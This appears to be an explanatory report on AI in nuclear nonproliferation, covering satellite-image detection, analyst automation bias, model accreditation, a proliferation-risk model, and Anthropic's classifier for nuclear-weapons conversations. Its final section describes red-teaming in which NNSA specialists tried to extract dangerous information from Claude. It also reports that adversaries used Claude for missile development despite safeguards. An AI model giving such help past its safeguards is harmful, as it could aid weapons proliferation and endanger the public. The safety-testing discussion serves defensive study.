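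The standards also affect how an agency should explain a model's output. Tools such as LIME, which the Idaho team used on its reactor classifier, can show which part of an image influenced the score, but not that the conclusion is correct. Matzen and colleagues cite experiments in which users ignored such explanations, or trusted the model too much because of them. A good report would point to things another analyst can check, such as a new electrical substation or a double fence, whether or not the model relied on them.

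Pierson points out that American analysts are personally responsible for judgements that may influence military action. She argues that this makes them cautious about using models when no official guidance explains how a model's errors should affect their conclusions. An analyst who scans an image by hand can at least defend the result.

### Accreditation, training and labels

In September 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM) to evaluate how developers build and test their models (NGA, 2024). According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), the aim was a new government standard for judging whether computer-vision models used in national security are robust and reliable.

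By May 2026 NGA was inviting companies to submit models for a 90-day accreditation process, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation could give companies an advantage in competing for contracts, which gives them a reason to take part but also to tune their models to the test. NGA would therefore need to keep some of its test images secret and replace them regularly.

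Ninety days is long enough to test a model on archived images from several seasons and countries, but too short to learn how its performance changes over a year of use. NGA will also have to decide how much a developer may retrain a model before it needs accreditation again. If every update has to go through a 90-day test, analysts will use outdated models, but if no update needs a new test, the version that was accredited will soon be out of use.

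Testing the model alone also leaves out the person who reviews its output. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues urge developers to measure how well the whole system performs. Two detectors that make the same number of errors could produce different results in use if one mostly raises false alarms, which reviewers catch, and the other mostly misses sites, which reviewers don't catch. Accreditation could include a trial in which analysts work with each model on images with known answers.

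NGA has also created the GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT) course for people who develop or use these models. It held pilot classes in April and May 2024, and asks everyone who takes the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. A pledge is unlikely to reduce automation bias much, given how little a direct warning helped Sandia's participants. Practice on images where the model is wrong, with feedback after each answer, would be more promising, although the Sandia experiments did not test this because participants received no feedback.

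Readers of an intelligence report also need to know whether a person checked it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in June 2025 that the agency had begun circulating products made without "human hands", in a standard template that identified them as such. A commander who sees that label knows to be careful, but could better judge how careful to be if it also gave the model's version, the date of the image and the error rate on comparable images. The label should stay attached when someone copies the result into another database, or the next reader may mistake the result for an analyst's judgement.

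### Findings that a state can contest

The IAEA has to be able to defend its findings to the state concerned and to its own board. Under the model Additional Protocol, it must give a state the opportunity to clarify a question or inconsistency before drawing conclusions about it. The state can do little to clarify the matter if the agency's only evidence is a classifier's score. If inspectors present a dated image of an undeclared building with an unusually large power supply, the state can explain what the building is, produce records or let them in.

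Before relying on a flagged image, the agency should be able to show where the image came from and have analysts explain in their own words what is suspicious about it. It should also look for support from a different kind of source, such as trade records or environmental samples. It should keep the exact model version and settings, because without them it could not reproduce the result a year later, when the board might be discussing it.

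None of this requires the IAEA to publish the model, and publishing it could help a state evade it. If analysts use the model only to decide where to look, a state can contest the evidence without inspecting the software. It may still ask why the agency examined that place. The agency could answer by showing that it applies the same model and threshold to comparable states, and by reporting how often the model raises false alarms in each region.

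A search that finds nothing is the harder case. A state will challenge a false alarm, but it has no reason to complain that a model missed its secret plant. If the IAEA used such a search to support the conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, other governments would want to know how likely the search was to find a secret plant if one existed. The agency could not work that out from any single image, so it would need test results and a record of what people checked.

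Even technically sound methods could meet political resistance. Hyuk Kim, writing for Open Nuclear Network, notes that many states without nuclear weapons regard the NPT as unfair because it lets five countries keep theirs. They may object to more intrusive verification of their own promises while those five make little progress on disarmament. Kim also asks who should decide how many missed violations to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. He recommends that states with and without nuclear weapons develop the tools and standards together under bodies such as the IAEA. Taking part could make states more willing to accept the results, though a state that helped set the threshold would also know more about how to stay below it.

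### Fielding models quickly or proving them first

Pierson thinks American agencies are moving too slowly. She wants a model to make the first pass through images by default, with analysts scanning by hand only when they can justify it. Each new project would have a sponsor who needs it, criteria for bringing it into regular use, and an end date. Agencies would then have to adopt it or cancel it instead of running another pilot. She also wants approvals to cover retraining from the start, so updates do not need separate reviews.

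She argues mainly that satellites now produce far more images than people can examine, and that China and Israel have already built automated detection into their operations. She also complains, fairly, that agencies hold models to a higher standard than analysts. People searching by eye for Chinese missile sites missed between one and four of the 16, and nobody would have suspended manual searches for that reason.

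Pierson gives no error rates, which weakens her case. She writes that the technology is mature and that models sometimes outperform people, but her examples of Maven, China and Israel mainly show speed and widespread use. In the last public comparison for Maven, from 2024, soldiers identified tanks much more accurately than the software did. Pierson acknowledges that Israel's rapid use of automation has caused controversy over accountability and civilian harm.

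Whitworth put more weight on accuracy. He told The Cipher Brief that "we have to be correct" when NGA warns of a threat or identifies a target, and that he wanted several sources to support an identification. He still valued speed, and was pleased that the time NGA needed to run its models had improved by 80 per cent in a year. The Sandia experiments are a stronger argument for caution. People become less likely to find what a detector missed if it runs first, so an agency cannot assume that human review will make up for a detector's low recall.

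Pierson uses radiology as her model for dividing work between people and machines, and recent medical evidence partly supports this approach. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues in 2025, AI sorted breast scans by risk, and most then went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms. But a radiologist still looked at every scan, whereas Pierson does not propose that a person look at every satellite image.

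Relying on a machine may also weaken the skills people need when it fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Still, an agency that uses manual scanning only in exceptional cases should have its analysts practise it regularly.

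The evidence an agency should require before using a model depends on what would happen without it. If nobody would otherwise look at a region, a detector that finds half the sites is an improvement, as long as nobody treats an empty result as proof that there are no sites and false alarms don't take analysts away from better leads. If analysts already examine every new image of Natanz, replacing their first look with a model's could make monitoring worse, so the agency should first show that the model and its reviewers together miss no more than the analysts do now.

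The two sides agree on more than Pierson's language suggests. She wants people to remain responsible for judgement, and she calls for shared testing with unusual cases, harmless examples and different sensors, as well as written guidance on validation and keeping results open to audit. Her criteria and end dates could serve as a reliability test. An agency could run a model beside its analysts for six months, add known sites to the images, and record which ones the model and the analysts each missed. It should set the required recall before the trial begins, because it will see the hours saved within weeks but may take longer to notice the missed sites.

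## Whether detection can keep pace with AI-aided proliferation

A state trying to build a bomb in secret can use AI too. Allison and Herzog argue that AI may improve such a state's chances of success faster than inspectors can improve their chances of detecting the program. They built a model to show how this could happen, but they had to choose most of its numbers because nobody has measured them.

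### How AI could help a secret programme

A weapons programme needs experienced people as well as material and equipment. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they learn it through practice and cannot easily write it down. Allison and Herzog think that language models trained on scientific papers and technical manuals could replace some of this knowledge and guide less experienced staff. They add that 3D printing and simulation software could reduce the need for conspicuous factories and tests. A programme with fewer specialists, suppliers and buildings gives inspectors less to detect.

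AI companies train models to be good at mathematics, programming and science because customers pay for those skills. Allison and Herzog expect some nuclear competence to come with them, even if the companies don't intend it. Governments pay for most detection tools, and have often done so only after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, and tracking of trade and shipping improved after the exposure of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

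There is little direct evidence of how much AI would help. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The interviews cast doubt on whether monitors can find secret weapons programmes, but they are a range of opinions, not measurements.

### The Relative Advantage Index

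Allison and Herzog's model gives one score, P, to a state's ability to hide a programme and another, D, to the world's ability to detect it. The difference at time t is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

A negative index favours the inspectors. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. P then follows a smooth S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and levelling off towards a ceiling of 120:

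P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is in years and g sets the speed of growth. D stays flat between upgrades. In the standard case it rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the gap:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.1 reflects Allison and Herzog's assumption that monitors always have at least a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a programme.

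Their "Limited AI" scenario sets g at 0.23, which would double P every three years if there were no ceiling. The formulas then give these values:

| Year | P | D | RAI | Chance of detecting an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 | 46% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

P overtakes D after about 6.3 years. Allison and Herzog assume that states begin secret programmes at an average rate of 0.05 a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get R, the expected number of undetected attempts. In this scenario R is 0.17, so the probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R), or 16 per cent.

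They compare this with a "moonshot", a large early investment that raises D by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 in each of years 3 and 6, and also makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. The table gives their results for three speeds of AI progress, along with the overtaking dates that follow from their formulas:

| Scenario | Doubling time of P without a ceiling | P overtakes D, standard upgrades | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years | P overtakes D, moonshot | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years |
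|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | Year 6.3 | 16% | After year 10 | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 23% | Year 7.2 | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 33% | Year 1.4 | 32% |

With the fastest growth, the moonshot delays the overtaking by only about four months, so it achieves almost nothing.

These figures assume that states try equally often whatever their chances. In another version, as P rises well above D, attempts become up to four times as frequent because governments that had held back now see an opportunity. The chance of at least one undetected attempt under Transformative AI then rises to 76 per cent, or 59 per cent with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, they think it would help more to control the technology and give states less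 reason to want a bomb.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. That caution is necessary because nobody has measured P or D, and the points have no unit. The growth rates come from other fields, such as the spread of 3D printing and the pace at which computer chips and AI models improve, but doubling a model's programming ability does not make a secret enrichment plant twice as easy to hide.

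P can approach 120, while D never exceeds 59 with the standard upgrades or 82 with the moonshot. The would-be proliferators therefore eventually overtake the inspectors in every scenario, and the growth rate only determines when. Under Limited AI with the moonshot, this happens in year 10.3, about four months after the simulation stops. If the simulation ran to year 15 with no further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would rise from 0.003 to about 0.2. In this scenario the moonshot delays the problem by about four years, which is useful but much less than the near-elimination of risk that the ten-year figure suggests.

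The starting values also look too favourable to inspectors. With an index of −30, a secret programme begun today would have less than one chance in 100,000 of escaping detection. That seems implausible, given that safeguards largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991. Allison and Herzog chose the steepness of their detection curve to match an IAEA goal of about 90 per cent detection for significant diversions of nuclear material. But their formula gives 90 per cent only when D leads by about five points, and an undeclared plant is usually harder to find than a diversion from a declared one.

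Other choices make the model too pessimistic. It gives each attempt a single chance of being detected, although a real programme takes years and could make a mistake in any year. If the 10 per cent floor were an annual chance, monitors would find about half of all programmes within seven years. The standard upgrades also give detection no continuous benefit from AI, even though the same commercial models could help analysts search images and trade records. But agencies may be slow to use them, as the IAEA was still choosing applications in 2026.

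The assumed rate of attempts has some historical basis. Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024. Excluding the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of about 0.06 a year, close to the 0.05 they use. The true rate could be higher, because the count omits any programmes that remain undiscovered.

Changing the assumptions one at a time does not alter the order of the three scenarios, but Allison and Herzog find that the results depend heavily on how many more states would attempt proliferation if their chances improved. They also write that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk when AI progress is very fast. Under their formula, however, the risk would fall by only about 6 per cent, because the share of attempts that go undetected would drop from at most 90 per cent to 85 per cent. The wider environmental sampling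 they recommend may still be worthwhile, but it would have to raise the floor much further to reduce the risk substantially.

### Why states may struggle to use new technology

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects AI and 3D printing to have little net effect. He points out that a state that acquires a technology must still put it to use and fit it into an existing programme, and that other states will react with export controls, sabotage and closer monitoring.

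Montgomery's main example is the Khan network, where technology might seem most likely to speed up proliferation. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. The plans were incomplete, didn't explain the designers' choices, and were for a design Urenco had already abandoned. By one estimate he cites, Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler ones themselves took an average of two. Khan later said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure and trained staff to use what he supplied.

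Khan's network also exposed its customers, because they all used the same parts and intelligence services knew what to look for. By 2000 American and British agencies knew Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a ship that was then intercepted. North Korea did better because it chose a superior design and quickly learned to make the parts itself. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

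Allison and Herzog reply that AI, unlike centrifuge parts, is already in general use, so a state will have people who know how to work with it, just as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists formed the core of its military drone operations. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a drone pilot can practise cheaply and see at once what went wrong. Still, Khan's customers had plans but nobody to explain them, and a capable model might supply some of that explanation. It could not provide the workshops or the practice, and inexperienced staff might not recognise a wrong answer.

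A lack of knowledge is not always what stops a state from building a nuclear weapon. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced NPT members that understand the whole fuel cycle but have not built one. AI would change little for them unless they wanted a bomb. It could help a less advanced country more, but that country would also have to build more of the necessary industry.

Producing fissile material still takes uranium, equipment, electricity and buildings, however good the AI's advice. Montgomery notes that 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as ordinary ones and that heat probably helped reveal Kangson, a suspected enrichment site in North Korea. Printing the centrifuges would therefore not make an enrichment hall harder to find, though such halls are already hard to tell from warehouses by satellite. A state that printed its parts would also have to buy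 special metal powders, and those orders could give it away, as orders for metal tubes have in the past.

Montgomery is also cautious about using AI for detection. In one test, a machine-learning system that searched news articles for signs of proliferation missed known cases. He expects each new route to a bomb to provoke countermeasures that roughly restore the balance. Allison and Herzog also expect countermeasures, so the disagreement is largely about timing. Governments tightened controls after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network, both of which had already operated for years. If AI shortens the time a programme needs, an equally slow response will be less effective.

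### Screening AI conversations about nuclear weapons

AI companies can also try to avoid helping proliferators. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for its Claude models that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

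In April 2024, NNSA specialists started trying to get dangerous information out of Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company turned the list into a classifier, tested it on artificial prompts, sent the results to the NNSA to check, then refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic generated the more than 300 test prompts, rather than taking them from conversations, to protect users' privacy.

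The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were worrying. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 4 per cent. Worrying cases are far rarer in real conversations, so even a 1 per cent false-positive rate could make most flags false alarms. Anthropic also adjusted the classifier between rounds of testing, so the final scores may somewhat overstate its performance.

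By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. The classifier raised some false alarms, for example when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second program, which summarised groups of flagged conversations, identified these as discussion of the news. Anthropic reports that the classifier worked well in use but gives no error rates. In the successes it describes, the classifier flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own staff, who were testing Claude and did not know that the classifier was running.

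Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a bomb "security theater". The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building* summarises her argument that a model can only be as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic, whose announcement does not explain how much Claude helped the NNSA's testers. But Allison and Herzog worry that a model could make published science easier to use, which would not require access to secrets.

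Less than a year into the partnership, on 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. The order did not require Anthropic to switch off its classifier, but without the NNSA, the company would have difficulty updating the warning signs or checking new versions against classified knowledge.

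People seek help with weapons from commercial models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons (PBS News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) described the use of Claude in missile development despite Anthropic's precautions. These cases make attempts at nuclear misuse more plausible, but they do not show how much a model would help.

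The classifier probably offers more protection against individuals and small groups than against governments. A government can download an open-weight model (one with published weights) and run it on its own computers, where no company can see the questions. It could also train the model further on its own technical records. Allison and Herzog want export controls to cover open-weight models. Controls could delay the release of more capable models, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded.
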